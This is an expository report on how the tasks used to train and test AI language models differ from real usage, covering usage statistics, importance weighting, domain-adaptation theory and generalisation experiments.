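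### The long tail

Rare requests, like the museum volunteer's about the old catalogue, make up what statisticians call the long tail of use. In Anthropic's February sample, the ten most common O*NET tasks accounted for 19 per cent of Claude.ai conversations, down from 24 per cent three months earlier. The top ten tasks had a larger share, 33 per cent, of the traffic that software sends to Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, or API.

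These percentages depend on how finely the list divides work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into smaller calls to the API, and the classifier can label each one differently, so a programmer's single goal may be recorded as several tasks. Conversely, a broad label can group very different spreadsheets from many businesses under one task. Almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one, so most of the remaining variety is within the categories.

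Privacy protection hides more of the rare uses. According to OpenAI's guide to the first Signals release, the company combined rare activities under "Other" and added random noise to the counts, so that nobody could learn much about any single message. That release sampled 100,000 messages a month. A kind of request that makes up one message in 100,000 would appear in the sample about once a month, and the noise could easily hide it, even though people would be sending about 26,000 such messages a day at June 2025 traffic. The October 2026 release has a sample ten times as large and, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), covers 165 work activities, compared with the 333 available to the classifier that Chatterji and colleagues used.

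Training on the tail of rare requests would be expensive. Suppose 10,000 kinds of request each make up one in 100,000 messages, so that together they account for a tenth of all use. A developer that bought 100 training tasks for each kind at $1,000 per task, which is in the middle of the range Barber and Denain heard, would spend $1 billion, not counting environments. That is about what Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments in a year.

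Training tasks can be hard to build even with enough money. Suppose a ward clerk wants to find every patient whose follow-up letter never went out. To turn this into a training task, a developer would need a working copy of the hospital's records system, believable patient files, and someone who knows which letters the hospital should have sent. Confidentiality rules out copying the real files, which would be the easiest solution. Another hospital may also have set up the same software differently.

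A company's own codebase is a less obvious example, since models are trained on so much public code. A bank's payment system may use an in-house framework that appears in no public project, and an odd-looking line may be there because of a 2014 outage that two employees remember. Training on public code should help with much of this work, but the model has to get the framework's rules and the history of the outage from the files or from someone at the bank.

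Scoring is also a problem for less common languages. Suppose a school in the Faroe Islands wants a letter to parents in Faroese. A developer could translate an existing letter-writing task to cover this use, but would also need a grader that knows Faroese well. Far fewer people could check a model's scores in Faroese than in English.

### Public collections of conversations

Researchers outside the companies can read very few real conversations. Their best-known source is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a website and asked users to agree to the release of their transcripts, with identifying details removed. Unlike the companies' statistics, it lets researchers read the conversations and judge whether a category fits them.

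Most WildChat conversations are brief. Of the roughly 100,000 that Sheahan and Carroll sampled, about 67 per cent had no more than two messages from the user, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting. They also note that people who volunteer their chats may hold back more sensitive ones. Someone who knows strangers will read the transcript has good reason not to paste in a sickness record or a draft redundancy letter. WildChat is therefore a reasonable source of casual questions from a few years ago, but a poor source of office work or long agent sessions.

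WildChat's limits also affect the company studies. Nobody could read the private conversations, so Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifiers by comparing the model's labels with people's labels on WildChat conversations. The labels generally agreed, but the check covers only the kinds of conversation found in WildChat. The classifiers may be less accurate on a long exchange about a contract, particularly because they read only the first 5,000 characters of each message.

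Even a careful human reader would sometimes have to guess whether a message was sent for work. OpenAI gave its classifier "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of a message that probably has nothing to do with work, but a beautician might well ask it for a client. Such errors matter little for the finding that advice is far more common than programming on ChatGPT, because the difference is so large, but they matter more for small categories and for changes of a percentage point or two.

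Anthropic has tried an approach between publishing conversations and publishing only its own analyses. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of Claude's use, and Anthropic collected the data and gave them aggregate results. The company acknowledges that laboratories often choose the questions their reports address, while public collections of conversations lean towards casual use. In the pilot, outsiders choose the questions but still depend on Anthropic to run the analysis.

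### Traffic outside the records

Companies study only some of the conversations people have with their models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI used ChatGPT traffic to forecast the behaviour of new models. The main analysis excluded users who opt out of sharing their data, as well as ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex, employees' conversations and Temporary Chats, a mode that users can choose for individual conversations. It also excluded all conversations with attached files, because the processing system couldn't handle them.

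This sample would exclude the finance director's request both because it came from a business account and because it had payroll files attached. It would also exclude much other serious work. People attach files when the answer depends on the details of a contract, a set of accounts or a medical report, and these are the tasks where a generic answer is least useful. Williams and colleagues accept that their estimates best represent the traffic that remained after filtering.

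The usage studies also leave out some kinds of use. Chatterji and colleagues excluded business and education plans, people who opted out of training, users who gave their age as under 18, people who weren't logged in, deleted conversations and banned accounts. Tutoring made up 10 per cent of the remaining messages, a share that would probably be higher if the sample included schoolchildren. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) says its figures probably underrepresent business and technical use.

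OpenAI has published little about workplace use, but its *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* supports this. The report covers the first 90 days after a department starts using the product. Writing, research, programming and analysis made up most of the messages, and programming was the top task for technical teams, whereas it is a minor use on personal accounts. Anyone who judged all ChatGPT use by personal accounts would underestimate how well training models on coding matches what companies want.

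A developer may still know something about traffic that a study leaves out. Johnston and colleagues used an automated system to analyse Codex use by outside organisations as well as by individuals, and Anthropic's index includes API traffic. A developer can therefore learn from counts that many business customers want, say, insurance claims summarised. But because business conversations aren't used for training by default, it would still have to invent or buy claims to train on.

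People who opt out may also skew the records. They may be lawyers protecting clients, or people who dislike the idea of a company learning from their chats. Their absence doesn't change each task's share of use if they ask for the same things as everyone else, but if they opt out because their requests are sensitive, the records and any training data drawn from the same conversations both contain too little of that work. The published studies can't show which is true, because these people are missing from the data.

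### Use follows ability

Usage records count only the requests people make, and people make fewer requests that they expect to fail. Chatterji and colleagues found that requests for images and other media spiked when ChatGPT gained better image generation in spring 2025, and stayed higher afterwards. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (2026) describes another rise after a new image model in April 2026. People presumably wanted pictures before 2025 too, but a record from early 2024 would have given little sign of how many people did.

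EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) summarises a study of 207,049 sessions in which researchers used Claude. Data analysis made up 33.7 per cent of the sessions, though Anthropic estimated that it takes up 27.6 per cent of researchers' time. The scientists Anthropic surveyed thought that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results than analysis did. Claude may be better at analysis than at these other tasks, or analysis may be easier to hand over because the data are already on a computer.

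In Anthropic's June report, managers made up 23 per cent of survey respondents, but only 4 per cent of Claude sessions involved management tasks. Many respondents named judgement and managing people as abilities that AI lacks. The survey over-represents frequent users, so the two percentages describe slightly different populations. Still, many managers seem to use Claude for tasks other than managing.

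Usage records don't include people who stopped using the AI. Anthropic found that people who had joined at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, and about 4 points more often after allowing for the task, country, model and other differences. The longer-term users may have learned to use Claude better, but Anthropic notes that its data exclude people who joined a year ago and have since left, perhaps because Claude was little help. Anthropic also relied on Claude's own assessment of whether a conversation succeeded, which could count a confident but wrong answer as a success.

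Usage records probably underestimate the demand for work that models do badly. If a finance director gets a poor restructuring plan from a model and goes back to consultants, Anthropic or OpenAI may record only that one request. A developer who chose new training tasks in proportion to recorded use would train its models little on this kind of work, so finance directors would have no more reason to request it than before.

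## Theory of training on one distribution and working on another

How much a mismatch between training and use matters depends on how well the model does each kind of task. Suppose a developer trains a model on code, mathematics and advice, and people use it for all three and for specialised records work, such as moving a museum's old catalogue or finding letters a hospital never sent.

| Kind of task | Share of training | Share of use | Success rate |
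|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Code | 60% | 20% | 95% |
| Mathematics | 30% | 5% | 95% |
| Advice | 10% | 60% | 70% |
| Specialised records work | 0% | 15% | 40% |

The model's expected performance is the average of its success rates, each weighted by the share of that kind of task:

$$\text{Training: } 0.60(0.95)+0.30(0.95)+0.10(0.70)=0.925$$

$$\text{Use: } 0.20(0.95)+0.05(0.95)+0.60(0.70)+0.15(0.40)=0.7175$$

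The same model succeeds on 92.5 per cent of training tasks and about 72 per cent of the tasks people bring to it. Without the records work, which training left out, the success rate in use would be about 77 per cent. So roughly 15 points of the drop come from the larger share of advice in use, and fewer than 6 from the records work.

An average can also mislead within a single subject. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares an AI model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, with answers least reliable in the middle of each span. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But the long spans make up 80 per cent of the bridge, so the span beneath someone crossing it averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the longer ones still make up 80 per cent of the bridge.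 Gans's model assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly, which they aren't, but it explains how a system can improve everywhere and remain just as uneven.

### Reweighting the results

A developer that knows both mixes can correct a test score for the difference between them. The importance weight of a kind of task is its share of use divided by its share of training:

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

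In the example, code has a weight of 1/3, mathematics 1/6 and advice 6. Multiplying each result by its weight turns an average over training tasks into an average over use, because the training shares cancel:

$$\sum_x p_{\text{train}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,s(x)=\sum_x p_{\text{use}}(x)\,s(x)$$

Here *s(x)* is the success rate on tasks of kind *x*. The shares cancel only if every kind of task in use also occurs in training. Owen (2018) states this condition for importance weights in general in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lectures on the method. Records work would need a weight of 0.15/0, which is undefined. The developer has no results on records work to multiply, and more results on code can't replace them. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) imposes the same condition when it uses such weights to estimate a language model's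 score for a chosen mix of uses.

Even where the weights are finite, large ones make the estimate less precise. Suppose that the results of *n* test items vary independently with the same variance σ², and that item *i* has weight *wᵢ*. The variance of the weighted average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

An ordinary average of *m* items has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of items drawn directly from use that would be equally informative:

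$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

A test of 1,000 items in the training proportions has 600 on code, 300 on mathematics and 100 on advice. The item weights in these groups add up to 200, 50 and 600, for a total of 850, and the squares of the item weights add up to 3,675. The effective sample size is therefore 850²/3,675, or about 197. The 100 advice items carry 71 per cent of the total weight. The estimate's standard error is about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for 1,000 items drawn from use, and the estimate still covers only code, mathematics and advice.

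The loss of effective sample size can be much worse. Owen simulated a software project 10,000 times to estimate the probability that it would take more than 70 days. In his first attempt, he made every stage four times as long and used weights to correct for the change. The effective sample size was only about 4.9, and a single simulation carried 43 per cent of the weight.

The formula is only a rule of thumb, and Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) point out in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that it gives the same answer whatever one is trying to measure. In the invented example, advice has both the largest weight and the most variable results. Owen also gives a closer approximation that accounts for the results, and it puts the effective sample size for the success rate at about 162. The formula also uses only the weights, so 100 copies of one question about a family quarrel would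 count as much as 100 different questions.

### Differences that the weights miss

Reweighting assumes that the model does equally well on a given kind of task in training and in use. If it succeeds on 70 per cent of advice tasks in training but only 60 per cent of real requests for advice, its average in use is about 66 per cent rather than 72. This difference doesn't show in the weights, which depend only on how common each kind of task is.

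Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, study differences of this sort. Some relevant facts are not in the text at all. A medical student revising for an exam and a man of 60 with chest pain might type the same question. Other facts are in the text, but the model's numerical representation of it loses them. Weights calculated from that representation correct for neither. Lin and colleagues limit the resulting error with the inequality

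$$(\text{hidden error})^2\le \rho^2\,C_Y^2\,C_D^2\,\sigma^2\,\nu^2$$

σ² measures how poorly the visible features predict the model's losses, and ν² is the average squared weight, with the weights scaled to average 1. *C_Y* and *C_D* measure how much the missing facts would improve predictions of the losses and the weights, respectively, and ρ measures how strongly those two improvements are correlated. A developer can calculate σ and ν from data but has to choose plausible values for the rest.

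In the invented example, ν² is about 5.1 for the tasks that training covers, which equals 1,000 divided by the effective sample size. Large weights therefore make an estimate noisier and leave more room for hidden error. In experiments, Lin and colleagues got better results on the new distribution by training against the worst case the inequality allows than by using standard corrections, but that worst case depends on a guess about facts nobody has measured.

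### Why gradeable tasks are a biased sample

A small random sample of real use would be imprecise, but a larger one would be more precise. Choosing tasks because they are easy to grade causes an error that adding more tasks doesn't reduce.

Let *g* be the share of use that a developer can grade, and let *s_G* and *s_U* be the success rates on gradeable and ungradeable work. The true average in use is *g s_G* + (1 − *g*)*s_U*. A test made up only of gradeable tasks estimates *s_G*, so it is wrong by

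$$s_G-\left[g\,s_G+(1-g)\,s_U\right]=(1-g)(s_G-s_U)$$

The number of test items doesn't appear in this expression. If the developer in the example can grade only code and mathematics, *g* is 25 per cent, *s_G* is 95 per cent and *s_U* is 64 per cent. The test overstates success in use by about 23 points whether it has a thousand items or a million. A random sample of only 100 real requests, graded by hand, would typically be off by 4 or 5 points.

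The same reasoning applies to training. Suppose a developer starts from real requests and keeps each one with probability *g(x)*, the chance that a task of that kind is gradeable. The weight needed to restore the original mix is proportional to 1/*g(x)*. If the developer keeps 90 per cent of the requests for code and 1 per cent of the requests for advice, each advice task must count 90 times as much as a code task. If nobody can grade a kind of task, its weight is again infinite.

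The advice tasks that remain are also unlikely to be typical. The 1 per cent probably have a known answer and all the necessary facts in the prompt, while real requests often have neither. For example, weighting DeepSeek's travel-planning tasks more heavily would only give a model more practice at meeting stated constraints.

Statisticians call this general problem sample selection bias, and it causes no error if the selection is unrelated to performance. If models did as well on ungradeable work as on gradeable work, *s_G* would equal *s_U* and the error would disappear. There is little reason to expect the two to be equal after reinforcement learning, which improves performance on the tasks that developers could grade.

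### A bound on error in use

When weights are unavailable, a developer might still hope to limit how badly a model can do. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound of this kind for classifiers that answer yes or no. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the email of existing users and then given to a new user, whose email is different. For any classifier *h* in a chosen class, the bound is

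$$\varepsilon_{\text{use}}(h)\le\varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h)+\tfrac12\,d(D_{\text{train}},D_{\text{use}})+\lambda$$

A classifier's error in use is at most the sum of its error in training, a measure of how different the two distributions are, and the error that the best single classifier would make on both.

The difference between the distributions, *d*, is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the two disagree on training data and how often they disagree in use. The remaining term, λ, is the lowest sum of training error and use error that any one classifier in the class achieves. If λ is large, no filter in the class works well for both the old users and the new one.

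The proof compares *h* with that best classifier, *h\**. In use, *h* can be wrong only where *h\** is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in use is at most ½*d* higher than in training, where it is at most the sum of their training errors. Adding *h\**'s error in use, ½*d* and the two training errors gives the bound.

The bound is correct when applied loosely to the invented example, but it is almost useless. Any flexible class contains two models that agree on all code and mathematics but disagree on all advice and records work. These two models disagree on 10 per cent of training tasks and 75 per cent of tasks in use, so ½*d* is 0.65. Adding the training error of 0.075 gives an upper limit of 0.725 plus λ on the error in use, while the real error is about 0.28.

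For a language model, a developer usually can't estimate the terms at all. Finding λ requires correct answers to tasks from use, which are exactly what is missing when work is hard to grade or private. Estimating *d* from examples adds a further allowance for sampling error,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2V\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where *m* is the number of examples from each distribution, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and *V* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. For neural networks, *V* tends to grow with the number of weights. If it were a billion and the developer had a million examples from each distribution, the allowance would be about 680, although an error rate can't exceed 1. A restructuring plan isn't simply right or wrong either.

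*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) used a cruder measure to compare sets of training instructions with real users' prompts, and found that larger differences went along with worse results. This supports the idea behind the bound, but language models judged the answers, and a correlation puts no limit on how badly a model might do on a new kind of request.

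### Many models fit the same training tasks

In the invented example, success on records work does not affect the training score. If two models matched on everything else, but the first always failed at records work and the second always succeeded, both would score 92.5 per cent in training. In use, the first would succeed 66 per cent of the time and the second 81 per cent.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a structural mismatch, in which training rewards the wrong thing. In one example of such a mismatch, a system for diagnosing skin cancer learned to rely on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious marks. The ink predicted the diagnosis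 in the training images, so training favoured models that used it. When a process is underspecified, some of the equally accurate models would work well in deployment, but training does not favour them over the others.

To detect this, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the starting weights. Fifty image classifiers averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Ten models for detecting eye disease gave similarly reliable probabilities on images from the four types of camera used in training, but on a fifth type, reliability differed markedly between some models.

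They found the same pattern in language. They pretrained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and trained each one 20 times on a further task, again changing only the seed. All 100 models scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent on a test of working out whom a pronoun refers to. The researchers then measured the correlation between each model's choices and the actual proportion of women in different occupations, which the sentences gave no reason to consider. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and accuracy on the ordinary test predicted it poorly.

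When training data fit more than one rule, the rule a system learns can affect what it appears to aim for. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a program trained on the game CoinRun to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. By the end of training, it collected the coin about 95 per cent of the time. When researchers moved the coin, the program ran past it to the right-hand wall. Both "get the coin" and "go right" fitted everything in its training, and more levels of the same kind would not have distinguished between them.

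### What pretraining adds

A language model begins post-training with much more relevant information than the CoinRun program had. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and then finds a vase in the way. Its training doesn't determine whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. A language model's pretraining data presumably includes many accounts of people who were upset when someone broke their vase. Plaut notes that a situation unlike those in post-training may still resemble situations in pretraining.

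Some evidence suggests that pretraining leads different runs to similar results. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five model sizes, and found that all but a few outliers developed in highly consistent ways. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models trained from different seeds disagreed about the next word. The models diverged early in training, and only the larger ones later converged again. If this trend with size continues, today's much larger models should agree even more closely.

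However, the agreement was weaker for rare words and words that carry content than for common words and grammatical ones. The same is probably true of rare subjects, where a model has less text to learn from. D'Amour and colleagues also found that BERT models from different pretraining seeds differed systematically in their reliance on stereotypes and other shortcuts, even after further training. BERT is tiny by current standards, as are the PolyPythias models, which have at most 410 million weights. These results show that similar average performance can hide differences between models, but they don't show how large those differences are in current models.

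Pretraining also can't settle a question when the training text contains conflicting answers. When a museum moves its catalogue, some archivists would merge two records for the same vase, while others would keep both because each documents a different acquisition. The training text may include good arguments for both practices. If post-training never includes such work, it gives the model no direct reason to prefer one, so the model's choice may depend on habits from other tasks. The volunteer could settle the matter in the instructions, but only if they know there is a choice to make.

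### Failures too rare to see

Some faults would escape notice even if the training and test tasks matched real use exactly. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. If a developer examines 1 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-0.1}\approx 0.095$$

or about 10 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance, the developer would need about 30 million conversations. Finding no failures in a million is weak reassurance, because at the usual 95 per cent confidence level it is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in a million, 30 times the real one. Yet at ChatGPT's traffic in June 2025, a fault that occurred once in 10 million messages would appear about 260 times a day.

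Measuring the rate takes far more data than observing one case. Owen calculates that estimating it with a standard error of a tenth of its true value takes about 100 conversations divided by the true rate, which is a billion conversations here.

Training has the same difficulty, since reinforcement learning can discourage only what the model does during training. Even if the training tasks matched real use perfectly, a run of 2 million attempts would have only about an 18 per cent chance of including the failure even once.

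Importance weights can help here. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of deployment simulation, OpenAI's method of testing a new model on past conversations, sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the bias. Suppose a failure happens only when a user asks the model to delete files, which happens in 1 conversation in 1,000. If the failure rate among those conversations is 1 in 10,000, a million such conversations would contain about 100 failures. Dividing the measured rate by 1,000 then gives the rate for all conversations. But the developer has to guess correctly that file deletion is risky. If the failure depends on a tool that didn't exist when the conversations took place, reweighting them won't reveal it.

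### What a guarantee requires

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that no method can do without the main conditions of the bound for classifiers. The result applies to a learner that has answers for its training data but only examples without answers from the data it will be used on.

One of their proofs places the training examples at odd-numbered points along a line and the examples from use at even-numbered points. A classifier that can only cut the line in two can barely tell the two distributions apart. Every training example has the answer "no". In one world the correct answer at every even point is also "no", and in another it is "yes". The learner receives the same data in both worlds, so it has to give the same answers. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 100 per cent, so in at least one of them it is wrong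 at least half the time.

Similarity between the two distributions is therefore not enough to guarantee that a classifier trained on one will work on the other. A second proof shows that the existence of one classifier that does well on both isn't enough either. The two conditions together are sufficient, and otherwise the learner needs a further assumption or correct answers for cases from use. Including the missing cases at a very low rate in the training distribution doesn't remove the problem, since a sample of ordinary size might contain none of them. Reweighting can't replace the missing answers. The paper describes two problems that give the learner the same data, and reweighting cuts the error from 100 per cent to almost nothing in one but raises it from almost nothing to 100 per cent in the other.

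A high score on gradeable tasks therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will do well on records work that its training never covered. The model may still do well, because the proofs allow for cases where the correct answers in use are whatever would defeat the learner, and hospitals and museums don't set up their records to defeat a model. Ben-David and colleagues observe that people, animals and machines clearly adapt to new conditions in practice.

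Positive results need an assumption about how the world is structured. Plaut describes a proof that a learner can come to perform nearly as well as a mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when some mistakes are irreparable. The proof assumes that what the learner knows about one situation carries over to similar ones, and that the learner can measure similarity perfectly. A language model might treat the museum's catalogue like the databases in its coding tasks, and that might be enough to do the work. Whether it is enough depends on what the model has learned and what the museum needs, and researchers can find out only by testing models on tasks outside their training.

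## Experiments on whether ability carries over

To test whether an ability carries over, researchers train a model on one kind of task and compare its scores on another kind before and after the training. In many of these experiments, models got better at harder tasks of the kind they had practised. Gains were much less reliable when the subject or the environment changed. Training on checked answers improved open-ended writing far less than training on open-ended requests did.

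### From easy tasks to hard ones

Experts charge a lot to write and check hard problems, and they make mistakes, so developers would save money if easy problems worked just as well. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this mainly on Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Their questions ranged from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. They gave the model easy examples, hard examples or none, tested it on hard questions, and calculated how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

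$$\frac{\text{score with easy examples}-\text{score with none}}{\text{score with hard examples}-\text{score with none}}$$

Hase and colleagues compared how much easy and hard examples improve a model's accuracy on hard questions. Easy examples usually gave between 70 and 100 per cent of the improvement that hard ones did, though this share may start to fall when the difference in difficulty is large enough. For instance, if a model answered 50 per cent of hard questions correctly with no examples, 60 per cent with hard examples and 58 per cent with easy ones, the share would be 80 per cent.

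In some of their tests, the researchers only put eight or ten worked examples in the prompt and did not change the model's weights. Ten examples can hardly teach college physics, and the researchers suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has from pretraining. The ratio also doesn't show how large the gain is. If hard examples add only two points and easy examples do too, the ratio is 100 per cent.

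Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested whether a grader trained on easier problems could help a model solve harder ones. They used competition mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty. The grader learned to judge each step of a solution from problems at levels 1 to 3. The researchers then used its scores to train a model on problems at all five levels, without giving the model answers to those at levels 4 and 5. After this training, a model with 7 billion weights solved 34.0 per cent of a 500-problem test, up from 28.8 per cent. The best earlier result, from a model trained on all levels, was 33.0 per cent.

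Most of the improvement was on easy problems, where the model's score rose from 44.1 to 53.8 per cent. On hard problems it rose from 14.9 to 16.0 per cent, or about three more problems. The grader was more useful for choosing among finished attempts. In a coding version of the experiment, using the grader to pick the best of 16 attempts raised a larger model's success on interview-level problems from 3.3 to 10.7 per cent, although the grader was trained only on introductory ones. Even a hard competition problem has a right answer and a solution made up of familiar kinds of steps, so a grader that works on harder mathematics might still be no help with a restructuring plan.

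Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, dispute how far easy training goes. They object that earlier studies mostly relied on human ideas of difficulty, such as school grade. Instead, they estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using a method from educational testing. A model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

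$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

so it has an even chance when the two are equal. They sorted each of six question sets into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group and tested them on the others. Models did best on neighbouring groups. The further apart the groups were, the less the training helped, and sometimes the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

Human measures of difficulty were a poor guide to what is hard for models. The number of reasoning steps in a question correlated with its difficulty for models in a set of school mathematics problems (0.49), but not in a set of competition problems (−0.08). Hase and colleagues' easy questions may therefore have included many that are difficult for models. This can explain only part of the disagreement, because their results also held for a model-based measure of difficulty.

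Hase and colleagues compare easy training with hard training, whereas Kordi and colleagues compare both kinds with no training. If both kinds add little, easy examples can recover nearly all of the gain from hard ones and still not help much. Kordi and colleagues also trained on small groups of questions (about 130 for the school mathematics set) and used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

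Reinforcement learning can produce very large gains on harder tasks. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents in five simulated environments, using only the easy tasks or only the hard ones. The table shows the success of a 7-billion-weight model on hard tasks. The last column is calculated using Hase and colleagues' formula.

| Environment | Before training | After easy tasks | After hard tasks | Gain recovered |
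|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 17.4% | 77.5% | 81.4% | 94% |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 47.9% | 76.1% | 77.9% | 94% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 21.4% | 89.7% | 94.6% | 93% |
| TextCraft (making items in a game) | 16.0% | 47.4% | 57.3% | 76% |
| SearchQA (answering questions by search) | 10.4% | 21.1% | 27.0% | 64% |

Much of what an agent learns in such an environment is presumably how the environment works, such as which commands the shop accepts and what its pages contain. That knowledge helps as much with difficult orders as with simple ones.

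*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) tests separately whether training carries over to larger problems and to the same procedure in a different form. Most training methods helped models trained only on smaller versions of a problem to solve larger ones. When the procedure appeared in a different form, the gain was almost zero or negative, although training on a suitable sequence of data restored much of it.

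The result can also depend on how researchers measure success. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) counted how many problems a model could solve at least once in 128 attempts. Training only on hard problems raised this number, and training only on easy ones lowered it. But after long training on hard problems, the model could no longer solve some easy ones, and its success rate on a single attempt fell.

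### Checked mathematics and open-ended chat

A program can check answers to both easy and hard mathematics problems, but it can't check advice or most writing in the same way. Developers who train mainly on checked answers are therefore relying on ability to carry over much further than from easy mathematics to hard. Comparing a model trained by RLVR with one trained by RLHF reveals little about whether it does, because such models usually differ both in their training prompts and in what the grader rewards.

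Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the prompts and the grader separately. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba with 4 billion weights. Each run used the same training algorithm and went through 5,000 prompts 15 times. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), or chat requests such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. In some runs, a program or small model checked the final answer, and in others, a reward model scored the response.

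The researchers then tested each model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems, and HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. For open-ended requests, they used AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for response length.

| Training prompts | Grader | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
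|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Web questions | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Every run improved performance on mathematics and code by similar amounts. Chat training raised MATH500 scores almost as much as mathematics training did, even though only 4.4 per cent of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Mathematics training improved chat performance far less.

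The asymmetry probably comes from what each grader scores. An answer check gives two responses the same score if they end in the same number, however clear or complete the rest is. A reward model scores the whole response, and Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong one may also recognise correct reasoning. But it can reward a good hotel recommendation or a tactful tone only if the training prompts call for them. Replacing the answer check with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the training prompts were mathematics problems and 12.7 points when they were web questions.

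Much of the rise from 4.3 to 29.9 after mathematics training may come from the very low starting point. A model that has only been pretrained often keeps generating text after it should have stopped. On Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended requests, about a quarter of the model's responses ran to the 4,096-token limit before mathematics training, compared with 3 per cent afterwards. When Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Llama model that could already follow instructions, mathematics training raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training raised it to 35.1.

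The gains in mathematics also came quickly. With 1,000 chat prompts, the Qwen model reached 76.4 on MATH500, while its AlpacaEval 2 score was 34.8 and kept rising as the researchers added prompts. The larger sets also involved more training steps, so the rise could be due to either the extra prompts or the extra steps. When the researchers gave the chat-trained model a second stage of training on mathematics problems with checked answers, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. Training in the opposite order gave the highest MATH500 score of any run on this model, 83.2, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2.

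These are small models, and the leading commercial ones may behave differently. The pattern held when Yin and colleagues doubled the size to 8 billion weights, though that is still a narrow range of sizes. At 8 billion, mathematics training gave scores of 82.4 on MATH500 and 35.6 on AlpacaEval 2, while chat training gave 81.0 and 63.6. The experiment also covered only single responses without extended reasoning, so it did not test agents or the long chains of thought that current models rely on.

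Each run on the smaller model took only about three hours on eight graphics chips, but one comparison suggests that longer training would not have closed the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained from the same starting model on 46 times as many checked web questions, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

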